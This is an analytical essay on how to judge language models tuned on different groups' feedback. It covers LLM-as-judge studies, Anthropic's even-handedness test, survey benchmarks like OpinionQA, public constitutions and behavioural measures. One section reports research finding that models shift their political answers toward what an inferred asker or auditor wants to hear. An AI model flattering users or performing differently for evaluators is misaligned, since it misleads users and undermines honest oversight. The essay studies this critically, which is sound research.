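Outside judges may not know enough to judge well. In HUMAINE, participants declared a tie in 65 percent of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10 percent of their overall verdicts. The models may have been about equally safe, but Petrova and colleagues also suggest that ordinary conversation gives people little chance to notice a difference, since a chat about football seldom tests a model's ethics. They recommend scenarios written to bring out these qualities. Surveying the general public is therefore a reasonable way to find out which model people like, but not which is safe.

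Judgment by outsiders is also weak on questions of fact. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall mostly chose questions about competing values, such as whether to abolish the death penalty, which expertise can't settle. They caution that perceived slant is only one of several criteria for judging a model's political answers. Hall told Harrison that an answer users think is neutral may not be factually correct, and that an accurate answer may not look neutral. If people in both parties believed the same falsehood, their agreement would count against a model that corrected it.

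People can also misjudge their own interests. Kirk and colleagues give the example of participants who want a chatbot to seem human, despite evidence that this can do harm. Ignorance and short-sightedness are reasons to ask specialists about specialist matters, or to measure accuracy directly. They don't justify preferring the trainers as judges, because rating answers for a training set does not make a person better informed.

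The objection about standing is harder to answer. If the developers sell the B-model only to group B, as a sympathetic companion for people who want one, it's hard to see why group A's irritation should count against it, since members of group A don't have to use it. Their low score would accurately reflect their taste, but the developers could properly ignore it.

That defense weakens as the model reaches more people. Group A has a claim to judge the B-model once its members have to use it, for example because their employer has adopted it. People who never use a model may also have a claim if its answers affect how others treat them. If a trainer group is happy with answers that demean an ethnic minority, for example, the minority's judgment matters more than that of the trainers or a random sample of the public. Kirk and colleagues accept that a person's social position may affect their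 authority to define harm, and recommend being open about individual disagreements before combining ratings.

Somebody still has to decide how much each group's judgment counts. Wojtowicz and colleagues call this a governance question and do not try to answer it, but they observe that in pooled training the developer already decides it by choosing whom to recruit. Recruiting an outside panel also determines how much each group counts. If a national sample is three-quarters white, white people get three-quarters of the say. That may be fair for choosing a general-purpose assistant, but it is much harder to defend for deciding whether a joke about a minority is offensive.

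## The case for a language model as common judge

Researchers can have a language model score every answer instead of recruiting a panel. If it gets the same written instructions for the A-model and the B-model, it applies one standard to both. A matched evaluation can't easily do that, because one group may rate more generously than the other.

A common judge solves this problem even when the judge is itself too generous. Suppose it gives every answer one point more than it deserves. Both models get the extra point, which drops out of the comparison:

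(A-model's quality + 1) − (B-model's quality + 1) = A-model's quality − B-model's quality

A judge's bias affects the comparison only if it helps one model more than the other, and even then the judge's scores can show that the models differ. If the two groups' feedback had produced identical models, any fixed scoring rule, even one that counts commas, would give them the same average score, apart from chance. So if a common judge's scores show a gap that chance can't explain, the models differ, whether or not one shares the judge's preferences. Those preferences start to matter when researchers say which model is better.

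The judge also supplied none of the training ratings, so neither model was trained to score well with it, and it gains nothing if group A or group B comes out ahead. It is still subject to human influence, because its developer tuned it on other people's feedback, and researchers have measured social and political leanings in such judges.

A language model is also much cheaper than human judges. Ali and colleagues spent about $6,000 on participants, who rated answers 5,475 times, or about $1.10 per rating. At that rate, having three people rate 100 answers from each of 100 models would cost about $33,000. A small commercial model can score the same answers for a tiny fraction of that. Anyone with the instructions can also repeat the scoring a year later if the company that owns the judge still makes it available, whereas nobody can reassemble a panel of strangers in the same frame of mind.

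### One judge for more than a hundred models

Ali and colleagues made good use of these advantages. Their American and German participants gave 27,375 ratings to answers from a language model. The researchers chose a model without safety training so that participants would see both offensive and decent answers. For some answers, they told the model to respond as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. In about 85 percent of cases, people who rated the same answer on the same quality gave it different scores.

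GPT-4o-mini, with its randomness turned off, scored the models tuned on each subgroup's ratings. It rated toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked each answer as emotionally aware (1) or not (0). The table shows the differences between the tuned models, pooled over the seven base models, alongside the differences between the people who trained them.

| Groups compared | Quality | How the people rated | How GPT-4o-mini scored their models |
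|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal and conservative | Emotional awareness | Conservatives had 27% greater odds of giving a higher rating | Liberals' models scored 0.049 higher |
| White and Black | Emotional awareness | Black participants had 44% greater odds of giving a higher rating | White participants' models scored 0.046 higher |
| Female and male | Toxicity | Men had 18% lower odds of giving a higher rating | Women's models scored 0.035 lower |

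A difference of 0.049 means the judge counted about five more answers in every hundred as emotionally aware. The figures for people are odds, so reading them as percentages of the rating overstates the gap. Odds 44 percent greater would raise a 50 percent chance of a higher rating to 59 percent.

All three gaps between the models are statistically significant (p = 0.010, 0.001 and 0.002), and Ali and colleagues describe them as consistent across the seven base models, so they are unlikely to be an accident of training. The groups' models also differed only on the quality that the groups had rated. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings were less toxic than those trained on men's, but the judge found no significant difference in emotional awareness between them.

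Some of the gap could come from which answers were rated, not only from who rated them. The 138 Black participants can have rated at most 690 of the 1,761 answers in the pool, and an equal number of ratings from White participants would probably have covered a somewhat different set. All seven base models were also small, with little or no safety training, and all the questions concerned gender. Feedback from the same people might change a carefully safeguarded commercial assistant much less.

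Because one judge scored everything, the researchers could also compare the effect of who gave the ratings with the effect of how the ratings were processed. Using every rating, including those that conflicted, lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untuned models. Replacing the conflicting ratings with a majority vote lowered it by only 0.158. The 0.084 difference is more than twice the gap between women's and men's models, though part of it may arise because a majority vote leaves fewer ratings to train on. A five-point rating scale also reduced toxicity more than a choice between two options, by 0.242 against 0.198. The researchers tuned more than a hundred models, counting every variant, and matched evaluation could not have put them all on one scale. It might also have put conservatives' models ahead of liberals' just because conservatives tended to give higher ratings for emotional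 awareness.

### Less emotionally aware by whose standard

In the first two rows of the table, conservative and Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the answers they rated, yet GPT-4o-mini scored the models trained on their ratings as less emotionally aware. In the third row, women rated the answers as more toxic, and GPT-4o-mini scored their models as less toxic. In all three rows, the harsher raters trained the model that GPT-4o-mini scored as better.

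Harshness alone shouldn't produce this result, because DPO uses only which answer in each pair got the higher rating, and adding a point to every rating wouldn't change that. Two groups can train different models only if they order the answers differently or if one group's ratings give a clearer signal than the other's.

The groups may well have ordered the answers differently, because people can reasonably disagree about what emotional awareness is. One prompt in the study asked, in coarser language, why women are such a pain. The answer called women a blessing to humanity and praised them as caring and nurturing. One reader might find this a warm way to calm an irritated user, while another might find it patronizing and object that it ignores whatever upset the user. Participants often had mixed feelings about the same answer. They also rated a third of the answers they considered emotionally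 aware as stereotyped, and a fifth as toxic.

If this explains the gap, the model tuned on conservatives' ratings may be more emotionally aware as conservatives understand the term. GPT-4o-mini would then have scored it lower because it met a different standard.

Alternatively, the models may have learned less from some groups' ratings. Tuning on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings raised the judge's score by 0.083 over the untuned models. If a group rated nearly everything highly, its ratings would contain few clear contrasts, so its model would change less and score lower. In that case, Black and conservative evaluators might agree that their own group's model was the weaker one. The evidence on how consistently each group rated is mixed. On toxicity, conservatives agreed with one another a little less than liberals did (0.33 against 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement), but Black participants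 agreed more than White participants did (0.44 against 0.35). The researchers give no such figures for emotional awareness.

The quickest way to find out would be to show the finished models to the groups that trained them, but Ali and colleagues report no such test. The description "less emotionally aware" therefore reflects the judgment of GPT-4o-mini and the two people who validated it.

Ali and colleagues call those two people experts but don't name them, even in the supplement, or give their field, politics or ethnicity. They also don't explain what counted as agreement on toxicity, which the judge could score as any number between 0 and 1.

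The judge agreed with the two experts 85 percent of the time, which leaves an error rate three times the five-point gap between the groups' models. Random errors wouldn't matter much, because they would blur the gap rather than create it. But errors that favored one style of answer could create it, and a check on 50 responses is too small to show whether the judge made more mistakes on one group's models than on another's. A stronger judge than GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024, would probably match the experts more often, but the comparison would still be with only those two people.

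The judge's two scores may also not measure separate qualities. Tuning only on toxicity ratings raised the emotional-awareness score by 0.068, which was not significantly less than the 0.083 from tuning on emotional awareness itself. Perhaps people who avoid insults also tend to notice feelings, and the models learned both together. But the judge may have scored responses higher for general politeness.

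The researchers describe the higher scores from liberal, White and female feedback as improvements, which assumes that GPT-4o-mini's standard is the right one. This is hard to reconcile with their own argument that judgments of safety differ between groups and that developers shouldn't center the values of particular groups. They have good evidence that the groups' models differ, but to claim that some are better, they need a reason to prefer GPT-4o-mini's standard of emotional awareness to that of the people whose feedback led to lower scores. GPT-4o-mini's agreement with two unidentified experts is a weak reason.

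### Anthropic's test of even-handedness

The judge in that study was not one of the models under test, but in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded six models, including itself. Anthropic gave each model 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics in American politics. Each pair approached the same topic from opposite sides, for example by asking for a persuasive essay in favor of a policy and another against it. A model did badly on a pair if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

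The grader judged whether the first answer was better, the second was better, or the two were similarly helpful. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical notes published with the test, counted a pair as even-handed if the grader gave "similarly helpful" a probability above one half. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97 percent of pairs, xAI's Grok 4 on 96 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5 on 89 percent and Meta's Llama 4 on 66 percent.

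Claude did not rank itself first, which is evidence against crude favoritism. But the conditions favored it somewhat, because Anthropic ran the Claude models with their usual standing instructions, which ask for balance on political questions, and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can noticeably change the results.

Anthropic also checked whether other graders would reach the same verdicts. On a sample of 250 prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 94 percent of the time and with GPT-5 92 percent of the time. In a similar exercise with human graders, agreement was only 85 percent. Anthropic concludes that models are more consistent than people, even when they come from different companies. (Its 85 percent is a measure of human consistency, unlike the 85 percent in Ali and colleagues' study, which compares humans with the judge.)

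The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because most pairs were even-handed. Two graders who nearly always answered "similarly helpful" would agree most of the time without looking closely. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Anthropic reports a kappa of 0.76 between the two Claude models and 0.55 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92 percent of the time, but a kappa of 0.55 implies they would have agreed about 82 percent of the time by chance. Their agreement was therefore only a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Anthropic points out the imbalance and suggests comparing the graders with humans instead, which is fair if the humans judged a similar mix of pairs.

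The graders differed most over Llama 4, and the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* explains why. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only said that the issue was complex and that people disagreed, without doing what the user had asked. It also passed some pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive. Claude failed both kinds of pair. One could reasonably side with Claude, since an evasive answer doesn't much help a user who wanted an essay. But the two graders had the same written instructions and weighted parts of them differently. Llama's 66 percent therefore depends partly on which model did the grading, and replacing Claude with GPT-5 would change it even if the test stayed the same.

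### Whether a company's model can grade its own products

Hall, who had asked Americans to judge political slant for themselves, objects in *AI's Political Architecture* to this kind of evaluation because it uses a company's own model to decide what counts as biased. He has the same complaint about *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, a similar study that OpenAI had published a month before. That study divides bias into five kinds, including one-sided coverage and unjustified refusals to discuss politics. Hall calls both companies' work serious and grants that automated grading is easy to repeat on a large scale.

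Hall argues that a model that picked up a bias in training may be unable to detect it, much as partisans rarely think themselves biased. He also says that models' grades often differ from how Americans see the same answers. Even an accurate grade would not earn public trust, in his view, because "We don't let students grade their own exams". The companies do have something to gain, as Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* notes that the test appeared while federal agencies were waiting for guidance on President Trump's order that chatbots sold to the government be politically neutral. Hall himself is a paid adviser to Meta, whose model came last in Anthropic's test, though he says the work is unrelated.

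Anthropic's cross-check with GPT-5 partly answers the worry about self-grading. If Claude had favored Claude models, a rival company's model should have ranked the six models quite differently, but it didn't. The two graders' even-handedness scores correlated at 0.86. This is a rough check because there were only six models, and Claude scored one of them far below the rest. It also can't detect a bias that Claude and GPT-5 share.

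Publishing the requests and grading instructions helps with trust, because skeptics can rerun the test with a grader of their choice. Anthropic still chose what to test, and it concedes that a different measure of political bias might give quite different results.

The cross-check doesn't address Hall's claim that models and the public see bias differently. Grok is the most striking case. Claude rated it 96 percent even-handed, while Hall's respondents thought it leaned further left than any other model. Both findings could be right, because Anthropic mostly asked for help with a stated position, whereas Hall and his colleagues asked open questions and showed people the models' answers. A model could write equally good essays for and against the death penalty and still favor abolition when someone asks whether to abolish it. So part of the disagreement may come from what the models were asked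 rather than from who graded the answers. To separate the two, people and models would have to judge the same pairs. Anthropic collected human judgments but doesn't report separately how often they matched Claude's.

Hall suggested that companies add ratings by users and outside organizations to their system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic kept the automated approach in its 2026 reports. Its *Election safeguards update*, published in April, gave scores of 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For its September system card, Anthropic used the same number of pairs and topics, again with a Claude model as grader. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 percent without standing instructions, up from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5. Most of the gain came from requests to write funny stories with a political point or to persuade the user of something.

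The September card also warns that scores for older models differ from those in earlier cards because of routine updates to the evaluation, so only scores from the same round are safe to compare. The scores are also approaching 100 percent. At 98.3 percent, Claude found fault with only about 23 of the 1,350 pairs. If human graders still disagree about close to 15 percent of pairs, many readers would find fault with more.

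## The case for opinion surveys and public principles as the standard

Human graders could replace Claude in Anthropic's test, but they would still apply Anthropic's idea of even-handedness. A researcher who wants a standard that neither the developer nor the trainer groups chose can take one from the public. That standard could be a set of poll results or a list of principles that ordinary people drafted for AI systems to follow.

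Polls such as Pew Research Center's are a useful standard partly because the respondents have never seen the A-model or the B-model, so they can't favor one out of loyalty or because they like its tone. Pew surveys thousands of Americans at a time about subjects such as guns, privacy and health. Experts choose the topics and word the questions, and pollsters weight the answers so that the sample better matches the country. As with a common judge, researchers can use the poll results to hold every model to the same standard. Pew also records each respondent's party, age and religion, so researchers can find out whose opinions a model's answers resemble without asking anybody whether the answers are good.

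Polls are no longer an independent standard if researchers also use them to build the training feedback, as Törnberg and colleagues did with their simulated audiences. Polls record what people think about an issue such as the death penalty, but not how they want a chatbot to discuss it. Publicly drafted principles do record this, and the people who draft them need not have rated any answers.

### From a poll to a score

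An opinion-survey benchmark compares a model's answers to poll questions with the answers of human groups. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced one called OpinionQA, built from 15 Pew polls. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions and the answers of 60 American demographic groups.

The researchers show the model a question with lettered options. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text, so the researchers can read the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" without having it write an answer. They exclude the option to refuse and any other text the model might have written, then scale the remaining probabilities to add up to 100 percent.

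Suppose a question asks how much people worry about crime, and the A-model and two groups answer as follows (the figures are invented).

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-model | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Liberals | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Conservatives | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

OpinionQA measures how much probability would have to move to turn one row into another, and how far. To match the liberals, 10 percent of the A-model's probability has to move two steps, from the first option to the third, which gives a distance of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The distance to the conservatives is 1.2. The score is then:

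score = 1 − distance / (number of options − 1)

The A-model scores 1 − 0.2/3 = 0.93 with liberals and 1 − 1.2/3 = 0.60 with conservatives. Its overall score with each group is the average over all the questions.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) did much the same across countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. The paper measures similarity with a different formula, 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the options, so "a fair amount" counts as no closer to "a great deal" than "not at all" does.

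Both benchmarks compare the whole spread of answers, so a model that favors no answer can score higher than one that always gives a group's most common answer. In the example, a model that always chose "a great deal", the liberals' most common answer, would score 0.67 with liberals, while a model that gave each option 25 percent would score 0.83.

### What the scores suggest about raters

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. OpenAI's davinci, which had only initial training, scored 0.774 for similarity to liberals' opinions and 0.773 for similarity to conservatives'. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was tuned with human feedback, was further from both groups, especially conservatives, with scores of 0.721 and 0.683. Its scores were lower partly because it usually put more than 99 percent of its probability on one option. For example, it approved of President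 Biden more than 99 percent of the time, which the researchers call almost a caricature of liberal opinion.

The answers from OpenAI's tuned models came closest to the opinions of liberal, well-educated and high-income people. Santurkar and colleagues note that these groups resemble InstructGPT's contractors, who were mostly young and college-educated. Almost none of the contractors were over 65, and every model matched that age group poorly. The raters seem to have influenced the models, but the researchers don't conclude this because OpenAI hasn't published who rated answers for its commercial models.

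Durmus and colleagues found that an Anthropic model gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Most of the model's human feedback came from North Americans, but when the researchers varied the amount of feedback training, they were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. The mostly English text it first learned from could explain the pattern instead.

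Neither study varied who gave the feedback. Giving OpinionQA to the A-model and the B-model would show which way each group had moved its copy, but not whether the move was an improvement. Santurkar and colleagues call their dataset a probe rather than a benchmark for developers to optimize, because a model that closely matched a group could also reproduce its racism.

It isn't clear that a good assistant should reproduce the public's divisions. On a GlobalOpinionQA question about whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, 41 percent of Americans and 83 percent of Russians chose the economy, while the model gave that answer a probability of 1.35 percent. Even if the model is overconfident, one that matched Americans perfectly would choose the economy in about four conversations out of ten, which would not make any individual user better off.

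### Principles written by the public

Anthropic trains its models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. In this method, Constitutional AI, a model picks which of two answers better fits the principles, and its choices replace human ratings of harmlessness. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had members of the public write the list.

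The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the country on age, gender, income and geography, excluding people who knew nothing about generative AI. The participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive or irrelevant statements, 275 remained.

To choose among them, the researchers sorted the voters into two clusters by how they had voted, and multiplied the levels of agreement:

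consensus = share of cluster 1 that agrees × share of cluster 2 that agrees

A statement with 90 percent support in one cluster and 80 percent in the other scores 0.72, just below the cutoff of 0.723. The researchers set the cutoff there to get 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. About half the concepts in the two lists overlapped. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and on serving people with disabilities, and it more often described good behavior than prohibited bad behavior.

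Huang and colleagues then trained one model on each list and kept everything else the same, including the random seed. Their experiment is like a rater-influence study in which the principles vary instead of the raters.

| Test | Public's principles | Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo rating) | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
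| Harmlessness (Elo rating) | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

Hired American raters judged head-to-head comparisons between the models, and an Elo rating summarizes the wins and losses. A gap of 22 points corresponds to a win rate of about 53 percent, so the raters saw little difference between the models. The paper's text describes the gap as barely significant and in favor of Anthropic's principles, but its table labels the row "harmfulness", which would reverse the result.

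The two models did differ on a test of social bias, which asks questions that the given information can't settle and checks whether the model falls back on a stereotype. The model trained on the public's principles was less biased in all nine categories, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. The disability result fits the public's emphasis on accessibility, though Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well either model followed its principles.

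The OpinionQA result is more surprising. The public's principles came from a representative group of Americans, but the model trained on them was less representative by the survey standard. It scored two to three percentage points lower than the other model with every political group, from very conservative to very liberal.

Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model more often declined to give opinions on political questions, as one would expect from the principles about impartiality. If so, the public got roughly what it asked for, but this counted as a failure on OpinionQA. The two public standards measure different things, and the principles seem the better guide for an assistant that talks to everybody, because someone who opposes abortion may still not want a chatbot that campaigns against it.

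Principles have their own drawback as a standard for judging models from rival groups. The consensus formula removes statements that one cluster supports and the other rejects. This makes sense for writing a shared assistant's rules, but it omits many of the issues that liberals and conservatives disagree about, which is where their models are likely to differ.

### Ranking models against the public's principles

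Huang and colleagues used the principles for training, while *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) used them to judge trained models. The training feedback came from PRISM, Kirk and colleagues' collection of ratings from around the world, so the people who trained the models and the people who wrote the principles were separate groups.

Sana and colleagues tested whether a demographically balanced panel would train a better model than all the raters who happened to take part. They used sortition, the lottery method used to select citizens' assemblies, to draw 145 of PRISM's raters. The panel matched American adults on seven characteristics, including age, religion and education, but not politics. The researchers then used DPO to tune copies of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. One copy learned from the panel, another from all 1,394 raters,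 and a third from PRISM's own representative American sample of 230. A fourth learned from everyone, with each person's ratings weighted by their chance of selection for the panel.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each of 75 public principles. The four tuned models and an untuned one answered all 3,000, and GPT-5.2 ranked the answers by how well they met the principle. The panel's model beat the full pool's in 61.8 percent of comparisons (95 percent confidence interval, 60.2 to 63.4). The American sample's model came second, and the weighted model beat the full pool's only 52 percent of the time. The order was the same for two smaller versions of Llama.

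The public wrote the principles, but GPT-5.2 interpreted them. For example, one principle favors the response that is "most friendly". If GPT-5.2 is biased toward one kind of friendliness, it may have written questions that bring out that kind and then preferred the answers that showed it. The model's biases could therefore still affect the result, as they can when a language model judges without public principles.

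Sana and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rank each set of answers five times, with its randomness turned off and only the order of the answers changed. The rankings agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.78 (Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the order mattered little. This is evidence that the rankings are reliable but not that they are valid, because a model that misapplied a principle would do so all five times. The researchers could have tested validity by having some American adults rank a few hundred of the answers, and they recommend human judging for future work.

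The panel's balance probably doesn't explain its win either. The quotas gave the panel an American mix of ages and religions, but only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States, and 27 were in Britain. If closeness to American values were decisive, the American sample should have beaten the panel, but it lost 57.6 percent of the time.

Repetition in training could also explain the ranking. Every model received the same number of updates, but the panel supplied only 5,737 comparisons, against 57,750 in the full pool. The panel's model was trained on each comparison about 20 times, the American sample's model about 12 times, and the other two only twice. The models with more repetition ranked higher. Sana and colleagues shortened the training of the first two so that they changed no more overall than the other two, and the ranking stayed the same, with slightly smaller gaps. But the panel's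 model was still trained on each comparison about a dozen times.

The weighted model barely beat the model trained on the full pool, which adds to the doubt. Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted model's training objective equals the average over all the panels the lottery could have drawn, so it should have gained much of any benefit from balance. A model trained on 145 randomly drawn raters would help settle the matter, but they did not include one among the five they ranked.

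### Whether a survey score reflects opinions at all

Public principles need a judge to apply them, while a survey score is calculated from probabilities with simple arithmetic. But it is unclear whether those probabilities represent anything like an opinion.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US Census Bureau survey on topics such as income and health insurance. Many models favored whichever answer was labeled "A". To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the options many times and averaged the results. Models without further tuning then gave almost equal probability to every option, whatever the question.

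This makes sense if the models were mostly reacting to the letters. If shuffling puts each answer beside "A" equally often, a model that always picks "A" will pick each answer equally often. Tuned models varied more from question to question, but their answers were still more evenly spread than people's. GPT-4 came closest to the census figures, but its answers were closer to them than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

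Evenly spread answers distort the comparison between groups. In the crime example, a model that gives each option 25 percent scores 0.83 with both liberals and conservatives. If moderates split 20, 30, 30 and 20 percent, it scores 0.97 with them. The model seems to share the moderates' outlook only because they are the most divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in the surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. The groups that untuned models had seemed to represent best, such as moderates and people on low incomes, had the most evenly spread answers. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models seemed to represent worst, had the least evenly spread answers.

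The newest models in that study were Llama 3 and GPT-4, which are now old. Three of the most heavily trained models, Llama 2 70B Chat and two versions of Llama 3 Instruct, did not fit the pattern before the shuffling but did afterward. Other evidence is mixed. In *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025), the small Llama 3.1-8B reproduced workers' tendency to report high job satisfaction but spread its answers about stress much more evenly than real workers did. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5-Turbo matched people worse on questions that divided them more. Evenly spread answers would produce the opposite result, but this comparison is between questions, not groups.

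*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) provides better evidence for more recent models. The researchers gave 1,540 Pew questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57 to 63 percent of the questions, and on 75 to 82 percent of those where the parties differed most. Adding one sentence about the person asking also changed the models' answers a great deal. A model that spread its answers evenly, or picked them by letter, would not react to that sentence. Evenly spread answers therefore probably don't explain the main results for recent models, though researchers should still shuffle the options and check each model against an even split.

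Rater-influence studies are partly protected because they compare two copies of the same model, so any shared habit affects both. The protection fails if one group's feedback makes its copy more decisive, since the score would change even if the copy's most probable answers did not. But Törnberg and colleagues' simulated audiences showed that tuning can move survey answers in a consistent direction. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) describes an earlier study in which political tuning in English carried over to four other languages, which would be unlikely if survey answers reflected only option letters and wording.

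### Who seems to be asking

Törnberg and Schimmel asked models 500 of the most partisan questions, and the models were closer to Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of them. The share fell to between 14 and 43 percent when each question began, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." It rose to between 85 and 93 percent when the introduction described a progressive Democrat instead. Describing a university researcher made almost no difference.

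Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models infer who is asking and lean toward what that person wants to hear. In a follow-up on 30 questions, they asked the models which answer an unidentified asker wanted, and the models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75 percent of the time. When asked to describe this asker, the models mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic in 94 percent of replies. The researchers acknowledge that a model's description of its own behavior is weak evidence of what caused it, but the change in the answers themselves is large.

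They also found that the models furthest left at the start moved furthest right for the Republican (a correlation of 0.80), and they take this as a sign of accommodation. This evidence is less persuasive because there are only six models and the starting position is part of both numbers.

Preference tuning may itself teach a model to agree with people, which complicates the comparison between the A-model and the B-model. Suppose conservatives' feedback produces a model that goes along with whoever is asking, while liberals' feedback produces one that keeps to its answers. If neither model is told anything about the asker, both might give the same mildly liberal answers, and the survey results would not show the raters' influence. To detect it, the researchers would need to run the survey several times, describing a different asker each time, and compare how the two models respond.

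### Matching each answer but not the pattern

Opinions on different questions are related. People who put great importance on family may also tend to respect authority, and a model could match a group's answers on each topic separately while missing the connection between them.

In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) compared ten OpinionGPT models with the matching groups in the World Values Survey. Their coauthor Alan Akbik had earlier helped to tune the OpinionGPT models on Reddit posts by different groups, such as Germans, liberals and older people. They also instructed Phi-3, an ordinary model, to answer as each group. On individual questions, OpinionGPT came closer to the real groups than the untuned Phi-3 in every case, and usually closer than the role-playing Phi-3.

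Williams and colleagues then calculated which answers rose and fell together from group to group. They compared each model's pattern with the one in the real survey, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. OpinionGPT scored 0.09 and the role-playing model scored 0.16. When the researchers combined the questions into 12 broad topics, OpinionGPT fell to about zero and the role-playing model rose to 0.24. Two random halves of the real survey matched almost perfectly, so noise in the human data doesn't explain the low scores.

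OpinionGPT is a small model trained on groups' writing rather than their ratings, so tuning a stronger model on preferences might work better. Still, its result is a reason not to read too much into an average score. If the model tuned on conservatives' feedback moved toward conservatives on OpinionQA, it might have picked up a few of their positions without the outlook that connects them, and its answers to new questions could be quite unlike theirs.

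### Lettered options and written answers

Users rarely give a chatbot a list of lettered options. Santurkar and colleagues left open whether the leanings they measured would appear in ordinary conversation, and the leanings may not always do so. Developers train tuned models to avoid taking sides on contentious issues, yet these models refused only 1 or 2 percent of the time in some of the study's tests.

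Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave tuned models multiple-choice questions and compared the probabilities of the answer letters with the models' full written answers. The probabilities heavily misrepresented the written answers and depended more on the format of the prompt. The researchers especially doubted the method for sensitive topics, where models often refuse. A model might give "B" the highest probability as its first letter but decline to answer when allowed to write. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports similar mismatches on knowledge questions, where the written answers were generally more accurate.

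*Survey Response Generation* (2025) compares several ways of getting survey answers from language models and finds that the method strongly affects how well the answers match those of real respondents. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political leaning, uses open questions alongside multiple choice because open questions are closer to normal use and don't push the model to agree or disagree.

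Surveys and open answers agree on some broad findings. Americans who read open answers for Westwood, Grimmer and Hall saw a left lean in most commercial models, and the survey studies found the same lean. But the models that Huang and colleagues trained also differed in ways that a survey score would not show. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's principles explained at length why it was real, while the one trained on Anthropic's principles declined to answer. Only the explanation is useful to someone who wants to know, but the model that gave it had scored as the less representative of the two on OpinionQA.

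## The case for measuring behaviour and task results

To find out whether an explanation of the moon landing worked, researchers can ask users afterward whether they think the landing was real, rather than which model they liked. They can also record whether people answer more questions correctly with a model's help, finish a task sooner, or change their minds about a policy.

The case for judging models by such results is that they are harder to bias than any panel's scores. Members of group A may give the A-model an 8 because they are loyal or because they rate everything generously, but neither will help them work out how many months they could live on their savings. The developers also tuned the A-model to win group A's approval, not to get people's sums right. Rival groups also often want the same result. People who hate the B-model's sympathy and people who love it all need the correct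 number of months before they quit their jobs.

Results can also reveal effects that users don't notice. If a model has slowed people down or shifted their politics without their knowledge, their ratings of the model won't show it.

### How much judgment is left

Behavioral measures still involve judgment, and some involve a lot of it. The table lists them from least to most judgment, with examples from the career-advice case.

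| What researchers record | Example | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a known key | Each model answers questions about the rules for unemployment benefits | Which questions to ask, and whether the key is right |
| Users' performance with a model's help | People use a model to work out how long their savings will last | Which tasks matter, and how to weigh speed against accuracy |
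| Later choices and attitudes | Researchers ask a month later whether people quit, or what they think of unemployment benefits | Whether a change is good, bad or neither |
| Conduct in scripted scenarios | A simulated user presses the model to praise a bad plan | What the model should do, and whether it did so |

Tests with an answer key are cheap and need no users, but they may miss most of what raters change. Huang and colleagues' two models, for example, did about equally well on general knowledge despite their different principles. Models with similar scores can still differ in how well they convey facts to users. Only a test with users would show whether the A-model's short answer left out a warning they needed, or the B-model's long one buried it in the fifth paragraph.

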